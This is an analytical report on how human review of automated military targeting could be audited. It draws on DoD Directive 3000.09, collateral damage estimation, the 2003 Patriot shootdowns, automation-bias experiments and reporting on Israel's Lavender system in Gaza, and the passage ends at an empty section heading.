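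Identification is much harder to measure in advance. The enemy cannot change the blast radius of an American bomb, but it can hide a launcher under a tarpaulin or move soldiers in civilian trucks. Engineers can test recognition software too, but the radar studies by Liu and by Shaya found that accuracy fell sharply when the terrain or the viewing angle changed. A table of identification errors would need a separate entry for each combination of place, sensor and enemy habit, and most would be empty at the start of a new war.

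The instruction therefore assumes that the target has been correctly identified. Analysts confirm that someone has positively identified it, and if nobody has, the process stops. The Joint Chiefs reworded the first of the five questions in 2015 to clarify that analysts are not responsible for checking whether the identification is right. In a footnote to that question, they cite feedback from operations that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. The most carefully quantified part of the process therefore does not address what the Joint Chiefs regarded as the main cause of collateral damage.

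The Belgrade embassy strike shows how this can go wrong. One of the two errors that go into the radius is the error in the coordinates, which is measured in meters around the right building. It does not cover coordinates that belong to a different building. An analyst could have calculated the danger to the neighbors correctly while counting the embassy's staff as people inside a Yugoslav arms agency.

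Software can also supply the identification. The Joint Chiefs define positive identification as an identification derived from observing and analyzing a target's characteristics. Their list of acceptable means ranges from visual recognition to "non-cooperative target recognition techniques", which identify an object without any signal from it, and automatic target recognition is such a technique. The definition doesn't require a second source or a person who looks at the image. Identification must happen once while planners develop the target and again before the attack, but the same software could do it both times.

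Intelligence agencies such as the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency also vet planned targets, *Popular Science* reported in *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online*. But several reviewers may all rely on the same data, as in Belgrade.

The Joint Chiefs leave the regional commands to write their own detailed requirements for positive identification, and some of these may well contain thresholds. An inspector general with the right clearance could check them, but an outside court probably could not. The Joint Chiefs also state that the estimation method neither adds to nor reduces anyone's obligations under the law of war. An officer who used a four-month-old image without permission has broken an instruction, but has not necessarily breached the duty to take feasible precautions.

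### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive's best-known sentence requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department's 2020 AI principles contain a nearly identical phrase.

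Most of the directive concerns what happens before a weapon reaches the troops. Developers must test hardware and software under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for further input. After software changes, testers must check that its safety features still work. Lawyers also review the weapon. New autonomous weapons generally also need approval from two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, both before formal development and before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

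Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected, are exempt from the senior review. The department includes systems whose software finds, identifies and ranks possible targets for the operator. A drone that attacks whatever its software labels a tank needs the review, but normally doesn't if an operator must first press "accept" on each label. The exemption makes sense if the operator examines each label, but the directive doesn't specify how closely anyone must look. The directive doesn't cover software that only proposes targets to planners and is not part of a weapon.

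| Audit question | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Collateral damage estimation (2015) |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks? | Senior officials approve most new autonomous weapons; operators and commanders judge each use | A qualified analyst; a higher authority if the estimate exceeds the cutoff |
| What do they check? | The weapon's design, test results and legality | Likely harm around the target, and that someone has identified it |
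| Against what information? | Tests under realistic conditions; none specified for a particular target | Tables of weapon effects and population, and images up to 90 days old |
| To what certainty? | "Appropriate" judgment, with no level | 10% risk of a serious wound or 1% blast damage; no level for identification |
| What record proves it? | Test and review documents; no required entry on how an operator judged a target | Worksheet, and assumptions in the target folder |

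### Could anyone fail to show "appropriate" judgment?

American officials left "appropriate" undefined on purpose. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the US government explained that no fixed level of human judgment suits every context, because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of the same weapon. It also distinguished judgment from manual control. In its view, a commander who decides where, when and why to switch on a weapon exercises judgment even if nobody approves each shot.

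One fixed procedure cannot suit both a headquarters and a patrol under fire. A warship under missile attack has seconds to respond, and requiring a sailor to confirm each incoming missile might get everyone on board killed. The useful human decision comes earlier, when an officer judges whether airliners are nearby and turns the system on.

The usual reply is that nobody can fail a standard with no threshold. Suppose an inspector finds that an operator accepted forty software labels in ten minutes, or one every fifteen seconds. The inspector may think this too fast, but the directive has no figure to compare it with. Its sentence on human judgment is also about how the weapon is designed. A weapon with a screen and a "reject" button allows judgment, whether or not the operator exercises it. A weapon can fail the required tests, and the three senior officials can refuse to sign, but these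 checks happen before the weapon is in service and give the inspector little help in assessing the operator.

The official explanation supports having different levels of human judgment for different weapons, but it doesn't explain why the level chosen for each one should go unwritten. The casualty cutoff could vary between operations but was fixed before the strike. A commander could likewise state, before activating a weapon or approving a list, which sources must support an identification and how many targets one person may review in an hour. A ship's captain and a headquarters planning next week's strikes would set quite different figures, and an auditor could compare each with its own log.

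However, the department removed the cutoff from its joint targeting doctrine in 2018. According to Defense Daily, Lloyd Austin, who commanded American forces in the Middle East and later became secretary of defense, was known to give field commanders flexibility when the cutoff would have blocked an airstrike they wanted. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued that a number like this is needed to force a conversation about acceptable casualties before a campaign begins. The department replied that its estimation process is rigorous and routinely updated.

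A number also makes it possible to learn from mistakes. Defense Daily quotes a proposal to look for cases where the model systematically predicts too many or too few casualties and to recalibrate it. Overestimates hold commanders back unnecessarily, and underestimates lead to deaths. The term "appropriate" can't be checked this way because it gives no prediction to compare with the result.

### The 2026 revisions

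In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, the official guide to how the services choose what to attack, but did not announce it. Bloomberg News obtained the text and reported on it in June. The document is unclassified, but the newest public edition is from 2018.

Its new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. The document also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix cautions that automation doesn't replace human thinking. Commanders stay responsible for following the law of war whatever tools they use. Asked about the changes, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational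 decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That statement is compatible with the chapter, which is about the future.

An audit would be harder if the operator only monitored the system and could intervene, instead of having to approve each target. The log would then record only interventions, whereas required approval leaves an entry for every approval, even a careless one. If the operator did not intervene, they may have examined the target and agreed, or they may have been looking at another screen. An auditor would need evidence of attention, such as which images the operator opened and for how long.

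The drafters also expect AI to corroborate targeting data by comparing what different platforms have collected. This could be an improvement if, say, a radar and a camera observe the same vehicle and separate software interprets each. If one model interprets both, it may make the same mistake twice. Several targeting experts suggested to Bloomberg that software could compare proposed targets with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. That would at least bring in information from outside the military's databases, something the reviewers in the Belgrade case never did.

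The directive is under revision too. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, gave the secretary of war 90 days to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that. The update must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's general policy, which is to speed up AI adoption and remove unnecessary barriers while keeping systems reliable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. That definition is closer to the "human monitoring" of the April doctrine than to approval before each attack. The memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment."

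The 90 days ended on September 3. News coverage up to early December shows no sign of a published revision, but this isn't conclusive, because outsiders didn't learn of the new targeting doctrine for two months. The most important question for verification is whether the drafters will keep the senior review and the sentence on judgment.

Some members of Congress want to put the directive's requirements into statute, and Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona has asked the department to explain its plans. His office warned against any revision that shortens testing, cuts safeguards or limits commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. In his letter, Gallego (2026) also asked how the department would keep adversaries from manipulating these weapons into killing civilians or friendly troops. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favors updating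 the directive's definitions over replacing them.

The pace of targeting adds to the difficulty of applying whatever wording emerges. General Michael Kurilla, who led American forces in the Middle East until 2025, said in the spring of 2026 that his command had built a system able to handle more than a thousand targets every 24 hours. That is about one every 86 seconds, though many teams work in parallel. An auditor would learn more from the number of people reviewing those targets, and the time each of them had, than from the official assurance that a human was in the loop.

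The same department recently wrote a more exact rule for its programmers. An instruction that took effect on September 8, as MeriTalk reported in *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, treats AI-written code as unverified input. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to security-critical or safety-critical functions, and each project must keep a record of the models, versions and significant datasets it used. An inspector could ask for that record. Directive 3000.09, by contrast, does not require an operator who accepts a software label to record which version of the software produced it.

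## Do people catch the machine's mistakes? Patriot batteries in 2003 and controlled experiments

A log entry showing that an operator accepted a software label proves that someone pressed a button, but it is evidence of verification only if that person knew something the software did not, or at least formed a view of the image before reading the label. Investigators of a few fatal mistakes have been able to determine whether the reviewers met either condition. Psychologists have run experiments in which they deliberately gave people wrong advice and counted how many noticed.

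### How a Patriot battery shot down a Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, in the first days of the US-led invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile hit a British Tornado at about 18,000 feet and killed both airmen. The aircraft had just begun its descent towards its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF inquiry, describes the decision to fire.

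A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a computer and missile launchers. In 2003 its task was to intercept ballistic missiles, but it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The computer classified objects by their flight path and other characteristics, including failure to answer the battery's identification friend or foe (IFF) query. A transponder on a friendly aircraft answers this query automatically.

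The mistake happened in four steps:

1. As the Tornado descended, its flight path met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide.
2. The crew, who were watching for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.
3. The battery sent an IFF query and received no reply.
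4. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

US Central Command also investigated and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). An auditor who compared the crew's actions with those rules would have found no fault.

Yet the crew's check added almost nothing to the computer's assessment, because the missing IFF reply that seemed to confirm the symbol was also one of the computer's own grounds for treating the object as a missile. As in the Belgrade embassy case, the reviewers consulted the same information twice. The reply was missing because the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery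 had not loaded it. The inquiry concluded that this made the accident more likely.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighboring battery's radio and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. That picture would probably have helped them recognize a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. Waiting might also have helped, because the Tornado's path was about to change and the computer would probably then have reclassified it. But if the symbol had been right, a crew that waited might have died. The US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and this crew's training had not focused on identifying false alarms.

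### What the inquiries could and could not establish

In April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk and killed its pilot, Nathan White (The Register, 2004). The system had classified his aircraft as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US secretary of defense, reviewed both shootdowns and the Patriot's overall performance. It found that the encrypted IFF mode had worked very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also found that air-defense systems shared much less information than people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone."

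The board's third criticism was that the operating protocol was largely automatic and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in this war the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for every missile engaged.

The arithmetic is the same as for the truck near the market. Suppose the software mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, an error so rare that testers would need tens of thousands of flights to measure it. Over 41,000 flights, it would raise about four false alarms. With nine real missiles, nearly a third of all alarms would be false. The actual record was not far off, as Patriot batteries engaged nine missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft. Trusting the system worked well in most cases, since none of the nine missiles caused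 any damage, but it also led to the deaths of three allied aircrew.

The British inquiry could be precise because much of the evidence was recorded before the accident. The classification criteria were in the computer, and the rules of engagement and the return route were in writing. Investigators also had the Tornado's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses. They credited the US Army's cooperation for the accuracy of their account, but could give only the most likely explanation for why the transponder was not working. The Defense Science Board, whose full report is classified, wrote that the data were often insufficient to determine exact causes.

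The board recommended more operator involvement and control. However, *Human Judgment at Machine Speed*, in Small Wars Journal, points out that H.R. 9729, a 2026 bill in Congress on autonomous weapons, exempts missile defense. More involvement helps only if operators can recognize a wrong classification, and an accident report can't show how often they do.

### Nine thousand civilians and 236 cadets

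In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave a simplified version of the task to about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They practiced five times with feedback, then did ten rounds with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some features partly or wholly hidden.

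After each participant's first answer, an adviser usually recommended an answer, and the participant could switch or stay. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right. This made eight conditions, plus a ninth group of rounds with no advice.

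People switched in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. With an AI adviser, the predicted rate was 20% for those who knew least about AI, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge leads to overconfidence in the technology. Participants who had failed every practice round switched on AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect practice scores.

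Switching was not always a mistake, since the advice was often right. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who relies on advice than of who relies on it too much.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) casts doubt on Horowitz and Kahn's earlier argument that ordinary adults were a fair stand-in for the junior personnel who identify aircraft. The researchers ran the same experiment on 236 cadets at the US Military Academy and compared them with 702 people from the original sample who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see everything they needed, the predicted chance of following the AI when it was wrong was 8% for cadets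 and 18% for civilians, after adjusting for practice scores and attitudes to AI.

The cadets got 77% of practice rounds right and the civilians 52%. Only people whose first answer is correct can be misled into changing it to a wrong one, so the cadets probably had more chances to be misled, and the real gap between the groups may be wider. But the cadets were volunteers at the start of their careers, they took the test three years after the civilians, and nobody's life depended on the answer.

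Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. The denominator is about the same size as the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the figure appears to include people who had already given the right answer and kept it. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer. An auditor who counted every unchanged decision as a rejection of the software could not tell them apart either.

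Wrongly rejecting the machine's identification can also be deadly. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had identified the plane correctly, and the crew overruled it under extreme stress.

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the description hardly affected the civilians. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets' trust is well calibrated. That might be true in service, but in this experiment the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other. An operator could place the same unfounded trust in a system that had passed its tests on sandstone and bare soil but was now being used over a city.

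### When every reviewer sees the same cue

People are much easier to mislead when they have nothing to check the advice against. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran two simulated drone missions, with 135 and 423 participants. Each trial showed eight pictures of places, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians, for about two-thirds of a second apiece. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave a randomly chosen opinion, and participants could change their minds before deciding whether to fire a missile.

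When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58% of cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their accuracy fell from 72% to 54% and from 65% to 41%, respectively. When it agreed, those who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, though its agreement was no evidence that they were right. Participants had committed to an answer before hearing the robot's, so requiring a first answer does not by itself prevent these effects. They could look at the picture for as long as they liked, but the symbol that would have settled the identification was no longer shown. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble military procedure, and their participants were not soldiers.

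*Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025) used a task closer to a drone operator's work. Seventeen people in virtual-reality headsets flew over a dark landscape, and a frame appeared around each object on the ground, red if an AI judged it a target and blue if not. They had two and a half seconds to press a button. When the AI was wrong, the average participant was right only 43.5% of the time.

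Adding reviewers did not help. The researchers combined individual answers to simulate teams, and a majority vote of eight people was right in 42.6% of the trials with a wrong cue. Voting cancels out errors only when people make different ones, and the same colored frame had pushed everyone the same way. Confidence was also a poor guide, since even participants who reported very high confidence were right only about 58% of the time. Across all trials, the eight-person vote was right 89% of the time, so a unit that reported only its overall accuracy would have looked competent while getting most of the cases wrong that human review is meant to catch.

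In a later experiment, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026, *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*) compared an assistant that gave its cue instantly with a slower, more accurate one. Individual accuracy fell to 50% when an instant cue was wrong and to 61% when a delayed cue was wrong. The difference was larger for simulated teams of eight, which reached 74% with instant cues and 100% with delayed ones. The delay gave people time to form their own impression, so their errors overlapped less and combining their answers worked again.

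The sample was only seventeen people, nobody in these "teams" spoke to a colleague, and the two assistants differed in accuracy as well as speed. Still, the result suggests a rule that would be easy to implement. The software could withhold its label until the analyst has looked at the image and recorded an identification, and the log would show the order of events. The rule can't help an analyst whose image does not contain the deciding fact, as was the case for Holbrook's participants.

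### Where review helped

The most realistic experiment, reported in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025), tested 36 active-duty US military personnel with formal training in finding threats on the sea floor. They searched sonar images from practice missions, with realistic targets added by the researchers. Software circled possible targets, with some false alarms and misses, and the operators clicked "Accept" or "Reject" on each circle. They searched three times with the software and once without it, over 24 hours awake.

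The trained operators caught roughly three-quarters of the machine's false cues, accepting between 21% and 27% of them, but they also rejected 17% to 22% of the correct ones. The software didn't help them find more targets, since they found 79% with or without it when rested.

These operators had several advantages over Baker's participants. They had up to three hours for each search instead of a few seconds for each object. They worked from the sonar data itself and could zoom in, measure objects and adjust the contrast. They had also learned the task before they had any software to help them. The experiment did not vary these conditions one at a time, so it can't show which mattered most.

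Human review can also reduce accuracy. The best face-recognition software is right more than 99.9% of the time, while the average person makes mistakes on 10% to 30% of comparisons between unfamiliar faces. According to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, people working with a simulated system of this kind did worse than the system alone because they overturned its correct decisions and missed its errors. A reviewer who is less skilled than the software and sees only the same two photographs can contribute little. Target recognition in unfamiliar terrain is different because the software may perform far below its test scores there.

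Telling operators how the software performs seems to help if the information is specific. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people searched for underwater mines with target recognition software whose false-alarm rate changed partway through. Those told about the change kept reporting mines about as readily as before, while the judgments of the uninformed group appeared to shift with the software's. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* tested a ship-identification adviser that was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog. The paper reports that meaningful communication from the adviser helped people judge when to rely on it, but a superficially human manner did not. By the same logic, a warning that the software has no reference images from this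 angle should be more useful to an analyst than a general assurance that it was extensively tested.

### What an auditor could measure

The easiest measure to take from a log is the override rate, the share of software labels that reviewers reject. A rate near zero could mean that reviewers approve labels without checking them, or that the software is very accurate. A high rate could come from careful or careless reviewers.

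The rate alone tells a reader little, as an example shows. John Murray, a retired US general, has said that tank gunners could qualify by telling friend from foe on 80% of vehicle flash cards, while experimental algorithms scored about 98.8% on recognition tasks. The Small Wars Journal article, one of whose two authors runs a defense company, uses this comparison to question human action as a safety standard. Suppose software labels 1,000 vehicles as military and 12 of those labels are wrong. Three reviewers then check the list.

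| Reviewer | Wrong labels approved (of 12) | Correct labels rejected (of 988) | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every label | 12 | 0 | 0% |
| Judges independently and is right 80% of the time | 2 | 198 | 21% |
| Rejects one label in five at random | 10 | 198 | 20% |

The independent reviewer is much less accurate than the software but still prevents ten of the twelve mistaken attacks. It also rejects 198 lawful targets, though a commander could have someone look at those again. The random reviewer rejects almost as many labels but prevents only two mistaken attacks. An auditor who saw only the override rate would rate the two reviewers the same.

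To tell them apart, the auditor has to know which labels were wrong, then count accepted errors and rejected correct labels separately, as Smith and colleagues did. This information is often missing in war. A strike may destroy the evidence of what the target was, and investigators may never check whether a rejected target was real.

Review time is just as easy to log. A very short review can rule out a real check, which is why the seconds that Israeli officers reportedly spent on some targets in Gaza attracted so much attention. But a longer review does little to prove that a real check took place. The Patriot crew had about a minute and could do nothing useful with it. In the sonar experiment, as the operators went without sleep, their average search with the software fell from 103 minutes to 73, but they found just as many targets, perhaps because practice made up for fatigue. They also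 trusted the software less, and their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. A minimum review time would have caught none of this, and a reviewer can meet one by leaving the review window open.

A supervisor can test reviewers without knowing the truth about every target by inserting labels known to be false and counting how many the reviewers reject, much as Smith and colleagues inserted targets into real sonar data. Someone must remove every planted label before it can reach a weapon, so this is safer in exercises and rehearsals than in live operations. It is the most direct of the three measures because it tests whether reviewers catch false labels.

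Tests with planted errors have weaknesses too. Small tests give only rough estimates. An analyst who catches 18 of 20 planted errors may have a true catch rate anywhere from about 70% to 97%. People also search less thoroughly when what they are looking for is rare, so a test in which every tenth label is false will probably overstate the catch rate of reviewers who see one false label in a hundred at work. Testers can also plant only mistakes they have thought of. Catching every bus planted in a list of tanks does not show that a reviewer would notice a burnt-out tank or a requisitioned truck.

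An examiner can also blame the wrong thing for a low score. Had an examiner shown the Patriot crew a simulated friendly jet whose transponder was not responding, the crew would presumably have fired, and the examiner might have sent them for more training. Repeating the test with the battalion's picture of the airspace on their screen would show whether the fault lay with the crew or with the information the Army had given them.

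## Lavender in Gaza: a human approval step that was reported to take seconds

According to Israeli intelligence officers, the person approving a target in Gaza sometimes checked only whether the voice on a phone was a man's, whereas the Patriot crew had tried to judge whether the object on their screen was a missile. The war in Gaza began on 7 October 2023, when a Hamas-led attack on southern Israel killed about 1,200 people. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, reported that the army had used software called Lavender to pick out suspected militants for bombing. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) drew on six unnamed officers who had worked with AI targeting software during the war. The Israeli military denies the officers' main claims.

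### From a rating to a bombed house

Lavender rates people using data that Israel has collected on them, such as their phone use and contacts. The officers said it gave almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It learned the typical traits of known members and looked for those traits in everyone else. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, lists traits that such a machine could use, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

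Human Rights Watch (2024) found a probable description of the method in a February 2023 lecture by the unit's head of data science. He described positive-unlabeled learning, in which developers give the software confirmed examples of one group, here militants, and a much larger number of people whose status is unknown. Without confirmed civilians in the data, developers can't simply count how often the software mistakes a civilian for a militant, so someone has to check a sample by hand. Human Rights Watch believes the tool in the lecture was either Lavender or another built on the same technology.

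Someone also has to choose the score above which a person becomes a suspect. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days when the army ran short of targets, it attacked at a lower threshold. The army therefore required less certainty on those days, although a shortage of targets is no evidence against anyone on the list. At its peak the list held 37,000 people. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the software also began to mark police officers and civil defense workers.

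About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had picked and found that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the software's output without examining the raw intelligence or the reasons for a score. For suspected junior members, the only remaining check of the identification was that the person was male, since the armed groups have no women in their military wings and a woman on the list had to be a mistake. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, did dozens a day and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". The army still had to estimate the harm to civilians before a strike.

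Twenty seconds is enough to tell a man's voice from a woman's, so spending longer on the same check would not have helped. If 10 of every 100 people on the list are civilians, and 3 of those 10 are women, the check removes the 3 women and leaves 7 civilian men among the remaining 97 people.

Another officer defended the practice, saying that in war there is no time to build a case against every junior militant. Working eight-hour days, 100 analysts would have needed about 46 days to spend an hour on each of the 37,000 names, or about eight days to spend ten minutes on each. The army hasn't published how many analysts it had, and it could argue that suspects would return to the fighting in the meantime. But Article 57 requires every feasible check, and a real ten-minute check is harder to dismiss as impracticable than an hour-long one.

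Names then went into tracking software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", which alerted a targeting officer when the person seemed to have entered the family home. The officers said the army preferred to attack people at home because they were easiest to find there. One officer added about 1,200 names to the tracking system on his own initiative when the pace of attacks slowed.

According to Human Rights Watch, the program tracks the location of a mobile phone, the same kind of evidence that led Quéguiner to doubt the legality of American strikes in Iraq. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes came from men who had given their phone to a son, a brother or someone else. Great Reporter's *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026) describes a similar case from *NAZA*, a 2026 documentary that Abraham directed with Rachel Szor. A soldier recalled the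 bombing of an apartment after the father had gone out and left his phone behind. The father's two daughters were at home, and the soldier said both died.

The film also describes the army using what children said to confirm that their fathers were at home, in one case by hacking a 12-year-old girl's phone, according to WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026). A child talking to her father is stronger evidence of his presence than the location of his phone, but it also shows that she is there. It is unclear how often officers had such evidence.

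### The military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told +972 that its software tools are auxiliary, and that an analyst must independently examine each target and verify that it is legitimate under IDF directives and international law. It told the Guardian, which published the same officers' accounts, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". That denial is hard to reconcile with the 2023 lecture, in which the speaker said his team ranked people and set a threshold. He also said that humans make the decisions.

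The IDF (2024) set out its rules more fully in a statement last updated on 19 October 2026. Under a standing procedure of its Intelligence Directorate, a trained analyst identifies each target and an authorized intelligence officer must approve it. The analyst may not rely solely on a person's inclusion in Lavender. An operational commander, who is not one of the intelligence officers, then decides whether to strike. In JNS's *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’*, a military source lists legal review and a reassessment using real-time information among the later stages.

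| Audit question | The IDF's description of its rules | The officers' description for junior suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks? | An analyst, then an authorized intelligence officer; a commander decides on the strike | One intelligence officer checks the identification |
| What do they check? | That the person belongs to an armed group or takes a direct part in hostilities | That the person is male |
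| Against what information? | The intelligence sources; a Lavender entry is never enough alone | A voice on a phone |
| To what certainty? | No public level | A score above a threshold that moved |
| What record proves it? | Not public | None described |

Both accounts could be accurate, since the IDF is describing its rules and the officers are describing what they did in the first weeks of the war. Units may have ignored the procedure, or a commander may have relaxed it for junior suspects. The officers described such an order, saying the army had given sweeping approval to adopt the lists. The IDF refers to the regulations "in force" but has published neither their text nor the dates of earlier versions.

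The officers' accounts also differ on timing. In the same +972 Magazine article, an officer called E. said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and ended mainly to save munitions. Others said that automatic approval began after about two weeks and that the list grew a few weeks later, when Israeli brigades entered Gaza. These statements are hard to reconcile, and dated strike files would show which is right.

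### Membership and identity

Approving a name meant accepting both that the person was a lawful target and that the records described that person. An auditor needs to examine the two judgments separately, because an analyst could be right about one and wrong about the other.

The IDF holds that anyone identified as a member of an organized armed group, such as the military wing of Hamas, is a lawful target. Under the ICRC's narrower 2009 guidance, someone is a member for this purpose only if their continuous function is to take a direct part in hostilities, so a full-time recruiter or fundraiser remains a civilian. Better software can't resolve this legal disagreement.

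One officer asked whether the label covered a man who helped Hamas without a salary, or one who had left it. Another, who had worked with the data science team, said the training data included civil defense workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. A strike on a ministry clerk could therefore be unlawful even if software trained this way identified him correctly, matched him to the right phone and found him at home.

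The film *NAZA* describes the opposite mistake. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* reports one interviewee's account of a night when the army struck the homes of several Hamas company commanders. The commanders were out fighting and survived, but their families died. Few lawyers would dispute that a company commander is a lawful target, so the army's error was about where these men were. The newspaper notes that the film gives no date or further details for these strikes.

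Checking for a male voice provided almost no information about whether the target was a fighter or whether the speaker was the target. A male voice does not distinguish a fighter from a police officer, or a man from his brother. For the same reason, *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) treats classifying a person and locating that person as separate stages. It uses Lavender as an example but describes the report's factual basis as debated.

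IDF spokesman Nadav Shoshani said Lavender was "not a list of operatives eligible for attack". UPI (2024) found the distinction unclear because Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target, which would make a list of Hamas members a list of potential targets. The IDF's answer relies on the difference between a suspected and a confirmed member. Whether that difference mattered in practice depends on what the analyst did to confirm membership.

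### What "10% error" can mean

A 10% error rate could refer to any of these:

- the share of people on the list who do not belong there;
- the share of civilians in Gaza whom the software put on the list;
- the share of militants whom it missed;
- the share of strikes that killed someone other than the intended militant, or missed the militant altogether.

Abraham's reporting supports reading the 10 percent error rate as the share of listed people who were wrongly listed, because staff drew the sample from people Lavender had already picked. For a list of 37,000, that would be about 3,700 people. The figure cannot be the share of Gaza's civilians whom Lavender marked, since a tenth of them would be more than 200,000 people, several times the number on the list. The sample also couldn't show how many militants Lavender had missed, because it included nobody the software had passed over.

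The error rate for strikes was probably higher than 10%, because a strike also depends on the target still having the phone and being at home. Suppose that 90% of the names are right and that both of these conditions hold 80% of the time. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, 72 of every 100 strikes would find the intended militant. The 80% is hypothetical, and nobody has published a real figure.

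Even as an estimate of the list's accuracy, the 10% figure has weaknesses. If the sample held 400 people and 40 were wrongly listed, sampling error alone would give a plausible range of about 7% to 13% for the true error rate. The staff apparently tested for affiliation with Hamas, which is broader than membership of its military wing, so they may have counted a police officer as a correct result. It is also unknown what information they used. If they relied on the phone records that had produced the scores, they could have repeated the software's mistakes, such as identifying a man as a militant because his phone once belonged to one.

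The threshold matters more than any of these. Suppose the sample came from a list of 20,000 people, 2,000 of them listed wrongly. The army then lowers the threshold and adds 17,000 people with lower scores, 40% of them listed wrongly. The longer list would contain 8,800 errors, or 24%. Staff would need to draw a new sample after each change to the threshold, and the officers didn't mention doing so.

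An interviewee in *NAZA* says Lavender had a 15% margin of error and linked 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers to Hamas members. If 15% of those links were wrong, there would be 9,000 to 10,500 wrong links. This figure doesn't correct the earlier one, because one person may have several numbers and the figure may refer to another date or threshold.

### Evidence since 2024

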